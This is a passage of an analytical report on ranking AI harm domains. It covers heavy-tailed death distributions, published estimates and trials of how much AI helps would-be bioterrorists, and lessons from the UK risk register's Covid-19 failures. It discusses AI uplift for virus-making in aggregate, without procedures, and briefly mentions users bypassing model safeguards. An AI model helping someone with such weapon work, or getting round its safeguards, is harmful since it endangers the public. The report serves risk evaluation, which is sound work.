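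A commenter objected that this compares wars with exactly 100 deaths to wars with exactly 100,000, when people plan for ranges. Grilo then calculated that wars with 10 to 100 deaths cause 251 times as many expected deaths as wars with 100,000 to a million. But this calculation used 1.60 as the tail index, and Clare and Martin had defined 1.60 as the density exponent, which makes the tail index 0.60. With 0.60 in Grilo's formula, the larger wars cause about 40 times as many expected deaths as the smaller ones.

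Grilo's other analyses use the share of humanity killed in each year, so they don't depend on that number. *Can a conflict cause human extinction*, which covers 1400 to 2000, reports that 98.8% of conflict deaths came from years in which conflict killed at least 0.01% of humanity, but 77% of all years met this threshold. The deadliest 22% of years accounted for 76% of the deaths, so deaths were much less concentrated than the 98.8% figure alone implies.

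Deaths from disease are more concentrated. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction*, which uses Marani's data, the worst 14 of 524 years accounted for half the deaths. But nine of the ten worst years were in the sixteenth century, when European diseases reached the Americas. Grilo had multiplied the recorded deaths in those years by 13 to 16 to correct for missing records. Grilo took this correction from Peter Brecke, a historian of conflict, who had suggested it for wars and called it "not much better than a wild-assed guess".

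Counting by year also makes tails look lighter, because it splits a six-year war into six smaller events. Clare raised this objection to an earlier analysis, *Can a war cause human extinction*, and a commenter made a similar point about pandemics. Grilo replied that yearly deaths are the right measure for extinction, since a population can survive a large total toll if births replace the dead. That is a fair answer about extinction, but an evaluator needs the toll of each whole disaster to find out whether a few disasters account for most expected deaths.

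### Where the tail stops

All these estimates describe disasters within the historical range, but the largest possible ones lie beyond it. The blog post *Rah Power Laws* recommends worrying most about disasters with an index below 1, including wars and earthquakes. The statistician Cosma Shalizi replied that in ten of twelve datasets he and his colleagues had examined, a power law was plausible only with a cut-off that makes the largest events extremely rare. Grilo similarly found that the tail of the conflict data falls much faster than a power law once yearly deaths pass about 0.1% of humanity.

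The tail can also be heavier than a power law. In the comments on Grilo's post about saving lives, Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the possibility of "dragon kings", events far larger than a power law predicts because a different mechanism causes them. Cotton-Barratt thought a powerful new technology could be such a mechanism. Grilo answered that tails can be lighter as well as heavier, so a power law is a reasonable middle assumption. That may hold for an average over many kinds of disaster, but it is weak support for assuming a power law in any one domain, where an evaluator may have specific reasons to expect a new mechanism.

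*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the economist Martin Weitzman, shows what happens to a cost-benefit calculation if nothing limits the tail. Weitzman called the result the dismal theorem. The argument starts from the fact that nobody knows how much the planet will warm for a given amount of emissions, or how wide that uncertainty is. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a distribution with a heavier tail than a bell curve.

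Severe warming makes people poorer, and an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them the less they have. In Weitzman's model, that value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and faster than the probability of such extreme poverty falls. Multiplying value by probability and adding up all the outcomes therefore gives an infinite total. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst futures, though Weitzman didn't recommend that. Capping the possible loss makes the total finite, but the result can then depend mainly on where the analyst sets the cap.

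William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under narrow conditions. The tail has to be heavy enough relative to people's aversion to risk, and the value of consumption has to become infinite as consumption falls to zero. Otherwise, the total is finite and ordinary analysis works. Nordhaus also thought the second condition was implausible because it implies that society would pay any amount to remove even a minute chance of extinction, such as one from an asteroid, and no society does this.

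Nordhaus's reply is convincing for a ranking that counts deaths equally, since the world's population sets the limit at 8 billion deaths. But Weitzman's point about limits still applies to domains with an index below 1, where the limit greatly affects expected harm. It would apply more strongly if an evaluator gave extinction extra weight beyond its death toll.

### How much concentration is enough

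In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes*, Tobias Baumann, who studies ways to reduce future suffering, proposed some tests for the claim that the worst cases dominate. One is whether the worst 1% of outcomes contain more than half the expected suffering. Another uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every outcome is equally bad, to 1, when a single outcome contains all the suffering. Baumann suggested a threshold of 0.75. For comparison, the coefficient for global income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

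A power law without a cap has a Gini coefficient of 1/(2a − 1) when its index a is above 1. It passes the Gini test if a is below about 1.17 and the 1% test if a is below about 1.18. Terrorism has an index of 1.4, so it fails both. For a log-normal, the coefficient depends on σ, the spread of the logarithm. It is 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2. Corral's fit for epidemics has a σ of 3.58.

Baumann concluded that wars and natural disasters give some support to focusing on the worst cases, while crime gives less, since police forces don't spend all their resources on murder. Baumann favored giving the worst cases a significant fraction of resources, but not all, and added that some of these cases may be so hard to prevent that effort is better spent elsewhere.

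The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* argues that even when a small percentage of outcomes contains most of the harm, those outcomes may have little in common. (S-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale.) A small percentage can also include many items. In one large collection of American English, half of all the text consists of just 0.27% of the vocabulary, but that is still 135 different words. The worst 1% of outcomes in a cyber domain might likewise involve dozens of different targets and methods, so an evaluator who tested for one dramatic scenario would miss most of them. A broad measure that slightly reduces many harms could also prevent more suffering than a narrow one aimed at the worst harms.

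### What AI incident records can show

AI has caused too few large disasters for anyone to estimate the tail of its harms the way Clauset did for wars. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) therefore offers a theoretical model. In the model, some property of an AI system, such as the computing power used to train it, varies at random. Harm is zero while the property stays below a critical threshold and jumps when the property crosses it. Perrier derives a power-law tail from this, but only by assuming that harm can grow without limit after the jump. The model describes one way a heavy tail could arise, but an evaluator can't use it to estimate the tail index for a real domain.

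Incident records are useful for studying frequent, smaller harms, such as injuries caused by dangerous chatbot advice. They can show how often these injuries happen, whether they are increasing, and how widely their severity varies. The largest recorded incident also sets a minimum for the severity of the worst case. But records leave out many events, probably small ones more often, because deaths are more likely to make the news than near misses. Leaving out small events makes the tail of the severity distribution look heavier than it is.

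A short record can also make a dangerous domain look safe. In the worked example with an index of 0.5, events with more than a million deaths account for 99% of the expected harm, but a record of 20 events has a 53% chance of including none that large.

More data would improve the estimate of a tail index only slowly. Its standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events in the tail. For Clauset's 51 wars, that is 0.07. An evaluator would need nearly 400 tail events to estimate an index near 1 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Those events would also have to come from AI systems similar enough to share one distribution, which is unlikely when the abilities of new models change within months.

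Expert forecasts don't fill the gap. The forecasting tournaments' estimates are far below the MIT survey's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, perhaps because one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of a million. If the higher threshold explained the whole difference, the tail index would be 0.62 using the highest tournament estimate, 0.35%, and 1.15 using the lowest, 0.01%. In the worked example, events above a million deaths would account for 97% of expected deaths with an index of 0.62 and 29% with an index of 1.15. Even that range is unreliable, because the higher threshold may explain only part of the difference.

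## Estimating the toll of an AI-assisted pandemic

No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, and past biological terrorism is a poor guide to its toll, since the deadliest attack in recent decades, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Researchers instead break the event into steps, from the number of people who might attempt it to the number who would die, and estimate each one. Multiplying the estimates gives an expected toll for domain C, the AI-assisted pandemic in the three-domain example.

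### The chain from attackers to deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, covers one route to such a pandemic, in which an individual or very small group makes a contagious virus and releases it. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so it covers only part of the domain. It multiplies six numbers:

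expected deaths per year = people with the means × share able to make a virus × share able to overcome practical obstacles × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Practical obstacles include obtaining materials and avoiding the police. "Trying" means spending at least a month on the project, and an "epidemic" means at least 10,000 deaths.

Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. The biologists are the smallest group, but they account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI assistance. In the table, the low and high inputs for the biologists are the ends of Righetti's 90% ranges, and the bottom row gives the product of each column.

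| Link | Low | Best guess | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with the means | 40,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 | 10 |
| Able to make a virus | 5% | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Able to overcome practical obstacles | 40% | 65% | 100% | 2.5 |
| Try each year, per million | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 | 100 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 10% | 20% | 40% | 4 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 10 million | 100 |
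| **Expected deaths per year** | **0.24** | **2,900** | **2.4 million** | **10 million** |

The low inputs give 800 capable biologists, one attempt every 42,000 years and about one death every four years on average. The high inputs give 200,000 capable biologists, an attempt every 20 months and 2.4 million deaths a year. The two death rates differ by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The share of capable biologists who make an attempt and the number of deaths per epidemic contribute two orders each, more than any other input.

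The high answer can't be right, because it implies an epidemic about every four years and no terrorist has ever caused one. All six estimates are also very unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Righetti therefore ran 100,000 simulations for all three groups, drawing each input at random from its range. The median was 2,000 deaths a year, and 90% of the results fell between 146 and 35,000, which is still a 240-fold range.

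The share who try is hard to estimate because attempts are rare and some never become public. Righetti counted roughly two people with science degrees in 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, or about 0.01 per million per year. For comparison, Righetti used plots to assassinate American presidents, which give about 0.1 per million. In a separate survey, experts and forecasters gave estimates for science graduates ranging from 0.01 to 100 per million.

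Righetti based the death toll estimate on natural pandemics, and the result depends on how much weight the largest ones get. Most of the sources put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### What AI changes

Righetti's main scenario assumes that, in a trial, AI has enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them write attack plans that a panel of security experts judged satisfactory. In the model, the graduates' success rate in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11%, and the biologists' rate doubles to 40%. The share of graduates who try also doubles, because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to achieve.

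The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and the 12,000 that AI adds is the figure to compare with the three-domain example. If AI could also help find new epidemic viruses, total expected deaths would be 52,000 a year.

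Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own numbers. Their median estimates ranged from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, so their agreement is weaker support for the model than independent estimates would be. In several cases, two reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input didn't overlap.

These totals are medians, but expected harm is a mean, which a few very high results can pull far above the median. If the simulated totals roughly follow a log-normal distribution, the means are about four times higher, at 8,000 deaths a year without AI help and 58,000 with it. An evaluator who used the medians to rank domains by expected harm would understate the harm in this one.

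### Forecasts of the whole event

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That rise would add 1,200 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, or 30,000 using Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

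OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, although most participants had expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that the risk was already 1.5%.

A later panel of 77 forecasters disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked them for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was still 0.3%, although this definition was broader and included laboratory accidents. A quarter said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more. The two panels had different members, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that experts may overstate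 how much a future test result would change their minds.

In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths assumes no such measures, so it is also an estimate of the deaths that safeguards could prevent.

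### How far apart older estimates were

Estimates of biological risk varied widely before anyone accounted for AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used three methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons would cause human extinction.

| Method | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes | 0.05% to 2% |
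| Chance of a pandemic from research on dangerous viruses, times 1 in 10,000 | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law fitted to past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% |

Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the expected toll ranges from about 130 to 1.6 million deaths a year. The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest.

Each method depends on a number that nobody could check. The survey participants gave their opinions, but nobody tested their skill at forecasting. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic would lead to extinction "somewhat arbitrary". The power law for terrorism assumes that a tail index of 0.5 holds even for attacks that kill 5 billion people. With the index of 1.4 that Clauset and Woodard's data gave for terrorism in general, the chance of an attack that large would be about 500 million times smaller. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's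 results are best read only as rough guesses, which is how they offered them.

### The sceptics' case and the evidence on novices

Sceptics point out that very few people want to start an epidemic, since it could kill the attackers' own supporters and bombs are much easier to make. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. This is good evidence that attempts are rare, but Righetti's model already uses a low rate of about one attempt a century before AI assistance. Even if attempts were ten times rarer, AI would still add 1,200 deaths a year in the main scenario.

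Some newer evidence about possible attackers is hard to interpret. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude chatbot for research that could have supported weapons development. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so the cases don't show how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

Past failures are another reason for doubt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, but its attempts failed and it turned to nerve gas. States have done more harm with biological weapons, though still far short of a pandemic. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War led to one outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Those who take the risk more seriously reply that much of the evidence that this work is difficult comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods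 have become simpler since.

Sceptics argue that laboratory work depends on skills people learn through hands-on practice, so written advice from a chatbot won't make a novice competent. This is the easiest of their arguments to test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. All had internet access, and half also had leading AI models without the usual biological safeguards.

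In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The 95% interval rules out a gain from AI of more than about 7 percentage points, which is less than the 10 points in Righetti's scenario. AI did seem to help people get further, since its users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

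This surprised Parry and colleagues' forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. The virologists among them had expected 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk for 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI increased the success rate from 5% to 25%.

The trial is better evidence about the models of 2025 than about current ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and chats. Of the 60 AI users who had requested materials for one task, 31 failed after using the wrong materials or method in their final attempt, and the models had often given wrong advice. This suggests that a lack of manual skill was not the only problem. Of the other 29 users, 12 (41%) succeeded. Those 29 may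 have been more able to begin with, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to the same rate. But models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much AI can help now.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that "know-how" groups together very different skills. People can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, and the simplest routes to harm need only the basics. The trial's low success rates suggest that even the basics are hard to combine in eight weeks. An attacker could take longer, but Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month trying, only a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year.

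AI has a clearer effect on work that people do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% with AI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute measured ability and did not estimate how many deaths might result.

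### Where the domain ranks

The published figures imply the following numbers of extra deaths from AI:

| Basis | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Righetti's baseline, with success 1.4 times as likely, as in the 2025 trial | 800 |
| Williams and colleagues, at 100,000 deaths per epidemic | 1,200 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 |
| Righetti's main scenario | 12,000 |
| Williams and colleagues, at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic | 30,000 |
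| Righetti's scenario with new viruses | 50,000 |

Any of these would put C first on expected harm in the three-domain example, ahead of the 500 deaths a year from A, bad health advice. But fairly modest changes to the assumptions would remove C's lead. If the trial's factor of 1.4 is right and attempts are ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, C's expected toll is 80 deaths a year, lower than that of either A or B.

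More testing of AI models would only partly reduce the uncertainty about the toll. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps with laboratory work and planning, and in Righetti's main scenario that help multiplies the toll by seven. Testing can't show how many people would try to cause a pandemic or how many would die, and the estimates for each span a hundredfold range. Intelligence agencies may be able to narrow the range for the number of people who would try, since they know about attempts that never became public.

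AI-assisted pandemics have a much stronger claim to first place on worst-case severity than on expected harm. Righetti's range for a single epidemic reaches 10 million deaths, or 100 million if AI helps find new viruses, and natural pandemics have killed tens of millions. Health advice and cyberattacks would have to cause far larger disasters than those in the example to compete, though loss of control could rival a pandemic if it threatened human extinction. On expected harm, AI-assisted pandemics are a strong candidate for first place, but the evidence doesn't establish that they lead. The central estimates are high enough to put them first but too uncertain to settle the ranking, and the deaths in A and B are invented. Confirming the lead would require equally careful estimates for the other domains.

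## Choosing a worst case: lessons from national risk registers

An evaluator who ranks by worst-case severity has to pick one toll for each domain. Because a worse one is nearly always possible, the evaluator needs to set a probability below which an outcome no longer counts as plausible.

The cut-off can decide the ranking. In the three-domain example, suppose B has three possible outcomes (a local outage with a 20% chance each year, a national one with 4% and a long grid collapse with 0.1%), while A and C have one each. A domain's worst case is then the largest toll with a yearly chance at or above the cut-off.

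| Cut-off (chance per year) | A: bad health advice | B: cyberattack | C: AI-assisted pandemic | Order by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 50 | None | A, B, C |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 1,000 | None | B, A, C |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 50,000 | None | B, A, C |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 20 million | C, B, A |

Each domain comes first in at least one row. Worst-case severity still depends on exact probabilities near the cut-off. If the chance of C were 1 in 110,000, its 20 million deaths would no longer count in the last row, and C would drop from first to last.

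Governments face the same problem when they write national risk registers, which list the emergencies a country should plan for. The British register is a useful case because the government has published its method and a public inquiry has examined how it failed.

### How the UK draws its scenarios

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version of it. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes".

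Under internal guidance for the 2019 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published, an event generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to count as likely enough. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable to it. The pandemic in domain C is exactly at the 1 in 100,000 threshold.

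The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact. Panels of experts and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work, then challenge the result. The 2019 guidance asked every department for a reasonable worst case so that the assessment would not compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

Each scenario gets two scores from 1 to 5, which fix its place on a grid:

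| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, explains that the likelihood and impact scales are both logarithmic so that very different risks fit on one chart. Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one before. The impact score combines harmful effects on human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations and public behaviour (such as outrage), so a scenario can score highly without a large death toll. In 2026 the government raised its rating for the loss of drinking water to "catastrophic" after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than it had expected.

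The likelihood score covers two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, and five years for everything else. The government uses the shorter window because malicious threats can change much faster. But using different windows makes the two groups harder to compare. An event with a 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance of happening within two years and about a 10% chance within five. A cyberattack with that yearly chance would score 3, while a flood with the same yearly chance would score 4. An evaluator who ranks deliberate misuse of AI alongside accidents should use one window for both.

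### One point from each curve

Each risk covers a range of possible events, and the more severe ones are less likely. The register compares risks using a single event from each range, so a department can raise a risk's impact score by describing a worse event, or its likelihood score by describing a milder one.

The tail of the distribution determines how much less likely a harsher scenario is. With Cirillo and Taleb's tail index of 0.62 for epidemics, an event at least ten times as deadly is about 4 times less likely, which is less than one likelihood band. With the index of 1.4 for terrorism, it is 25 times less likely, or two bands. Raising the death toll in a pandemic scenario tenfold therefore hardly changes its likelihood score.

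The two scores also have to describe the same event, but in practice they may not. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the Covid-19 inquiry, quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018. The briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The 3% covers flu pandemics of any size, but only an exceptionally bad one would kill 750,000 people. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which would be correct only if every pandemic were as bad as the worst case.

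A more detailed scenario doesn't solve this. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* points out that a detailed scenario may be almost impossible exactly as described. Its likelihood is meaningful only as the chance of an event at least as bad.

The death toll can depend on one or two assumptions. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the 2025 register's scenario has half the population falling ill, 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 deaths. This matches the 2023 edition, in which the Cabinet Office assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5% of cases would die. The same scenario would kill 336,000 people with a fatality rate of 1%, and 1.68 million with a rate of 5%. The definition of a reasonable worst case does not determine which rate to use.

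Different authors can also reach different likelihoods. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health security risk assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* uses a similar method to the register and the same five-year window. It puts the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, according to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*. The register gives its pandemic scenario 5–25%. The two documents may cover different events, since the agency wrote separate scenarios for the two viruses, as the medical magazine Pulse reports.

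### How the register missed a coronavirus pandemic

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British risk assessments consistently named pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. They had only one other scenario for human infectious disease, which covered every new disease except influenza. Hallett compares the deaths in the two scenarios:

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging diseases |
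|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

No entry covered a new disease other than influenza that spread as widely as influenza. The low figures came from the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus, in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee had advised the Department of Health that another emerging disease was likely, but that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. The department still used SARS as its only model, which Hallett calls a significant error.

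The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario left out all countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus. The 2019 scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Much of the 4,100-fold gap between 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from the other disease may therefore reflect the assumed response rather than the diseases themselves.

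A rule against duplication probably made the omission harder to notice. The 2019 guidance told departments to avoid scenarios with very similar consequences and to write generic ones that could represent a type of risk. Officials assumed that influenza could represent all pandemics. That was reasonable for estimating how many people might die or miss work, but a poor guide to what the country should build. When Covid-19 arrived, the UK had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could expand to pandemic scale. The government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, written for influenza in 2011. Its assessments had also repeatedly mentioned a national plan for SARS, but the inquiry asked for one and never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

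Hallett rejects the claim, made by several government departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so unlike past experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Earlier outbreaks of two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. This judgment benefits from hindsight, and Hallett accepts that experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest threat. But the criticism is modest, because officials could have written a scenario for a new disease that could spread as widely as influenza without predicting Covid-19 itself.

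Hallett identifies five flaws in the British approach:

1. Assessors relied too much on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and on its likelihood, which excluded other kinds of pandemic.
2. Planners concentrated on coping with the disease instead of stopping its spread, so they treated mass illness and death as inevitable.
3. They didn't allow enough for one emergency causing another, including through the government's own response. Lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and nobody had assessed that risk beforehand.
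4. They paid too little attention to long-term problems, such as poor public health, and to the people whom a pandemic or the response to it would hurt most.
5. They didn't connect the assessment to a strategy or to the skills, technology and equipment the country would need.

The assessments put a pandemic at the top of the list before one occurred, so the failure was in what the entry described, not in the ranking. Evaluators could make the same mistake by correctly ranking biological weapons first and then testing for only one kind.

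### The cost of more scenarios

Officials were warned ten years before Covid-19 that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction instead of one possibility to plan for. Dame Deirdre Hine recorded unease about this in her review of the British response to the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic.

Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, defended the system to the inquiry. She argued that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, and that the aim was to identify the capabilities the country would need and then adapt them quickly to whatever happened. She said the unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several pandemic scenarios.

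The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends using more scenarios but accepts that good ones take a lot of data and expert time. Three scenarios for each of the 95 entries in the 2026 register would mean 285 assessments. The Academy also warns that users may assume one scenario in a set is the most probable, or that the set covers everything that could happen.

However, Hammond's defence is less convincing for pandemics than for the register as a whole. Pandemics had been at the top of the list for over a decade, so they deserved a second scenario even if a gas pipeline explosion did not. Officials also need suitable capabilities before they can adapt them. The only pandemic scenario assumed that nothing would slow the disease, so it gave them little reason to build large-scale contact tracing.

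### Whether likelihood should count for less

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the 2019 method at the Cabinet Office's request. In 2021 it advised that priorities should depend more on the size of the impact and the country's preparedness than on likelihood, which is hard to estimate with confidence across all risks. Hallett agrees, and two former government chief scientific advisers, Mark Walport and Patrick Vallance, told the inquiry that focusing on likelihood was a mistake. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, argued that a very unlikely event with a huge impact will still have that impact if it occurs. That is true, but it applies equally to an asteroid strike, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on each risk.

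The Academy suggests an alternative grid, with impact on one axis and preparedness on the other. Assessors write a range of scenarios for each risk and estimate the harm if nobody does anything to reduce it. They then judge how well existing plans and safeguards would deal with the consequences, and start with the risks that have high impact and low preparedness. Likelihood is secondary, and is most useful for frequent events with good records. The Academy tried the approach on a flooding scenario with a group that included staff from the environment ministry and the Environment Agency. For an AI domain, preparedness could mean how strong a model's safeguards are and how much testing others have already done.

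This would make a ranking depend less on likelihood, but assessors would still need to set a minimum likelihood for including a risk. The Academy would apply the grid to any risk with a "non-zero likelihood", which excludes almost nothing. Without a higher threshold, the advice comes close to possibilistic reasoning, which means planning based on what could happen without first asking how likely it is.

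The pandemic case also supports the Academy's advice less than it first appears to. Influenza had by far the larger impact of the two disease scenarios, so ranking by impact alone would still have put it first. Adding a second pandemic scenario would have helped much more. Likelihood may still have played some part, since the 2019 guidance allowed officials to leave out a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. They could have left out a coronavirus pandemic for that reason, even though it called for different preparations.

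### What the government changed

The first change was to the pandemic scenario. An extract from the classified 2022 assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes a new pathogen with a high infection rate but doesn't specify how it spreads. The 2023 public edition calls the scenario "unmitigated", so readers know the death toll assumes no countermeasures.

Hallett's July 2024 report recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios altogether. In its reply the following January, the UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not depend on one scenario alone, but kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general emergency capabilities. It promised to make alternative scenarios more prominent and to state the assumptions behind each assessment more explicitly. It also promised to pilot the Academy's preparedness approach by 2026, and said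 in a progress update that work had begun (UK government, 2025).

The 2026 register's pandemic entry covers unknown pathogens, or "disease X". It rates a pandemic as catastrophic, with a 5–25% chance in five years. It assumes that up to half the population has symptoms, though the guide adds that the share could be higher or lower. Smaller outbreaks, such as Ebola and hantavirus, have a separate entry. Flooding has three entries, for tidal, river and surface water, because the government adds scenarios when the impacts or the planning needed would differ substantially.

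Most risks still have only one scenario. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published on the same day as the register, describes a single reasonable worst case for each risk. A review of the method is considering multiple scenarios, which the Academy recommended in 2021, but any changes will start in 2027.

The new pandemic scenario could also repeat the old mistake. The 2025 version still described a respiratory disease, but pandemics can spread through food and water, blood and sex, touch, or carriers such as mosquitoes. Masks and ventilation would do little against a disease spread by mosquitoes. The Cabinet Office says its approach now includes all five routes, and the health department has been writing a response plan for each. Those plans may matter more than how the register words its one scenario.

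### Applying the lessons to AI domains

An evaluator can assess more scenarios per domain than the British government can, because there are fewer domains to rank. Three scenarios for each of three domains would take nine estimates. The evaluator should use the same cut-offs for every domain, for example by estimating the largest toll that has at least a 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 chance each year. If the domains rank in the same order at all three cut-offs, the choice of worst case doesn't affect the ranking. If the order changes, as it does in the three-domain example, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off and defend it openly.

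Each scenario should also state the level of protection it assumes, which should be the same across domains. Righetti's estimate that AI could add 12,000 pandemic deaths a year assumes no new safeguards. Comparing it with the toll of a cyberattack on hospitals that have working backups would repeat the error of comparing 820,000 deaths with 200. One solution is to estimate each toll twice, with and without extra protection, as Saeri and colleagues did in their survey.

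One scenario should represent a whole class only if the same tests and safeguards would work for the rest of the class. Righetti's model, for example, leaves out anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person and would probably kill far fewer people than a contagious virus. That omission is reasonable when ranking risks by their worst case, but tests should still cover anthrax, because an AI model that refuses to help make a virus might still give someone a recipe for anthrax.

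## Writing worst-case scenarios for AI domains

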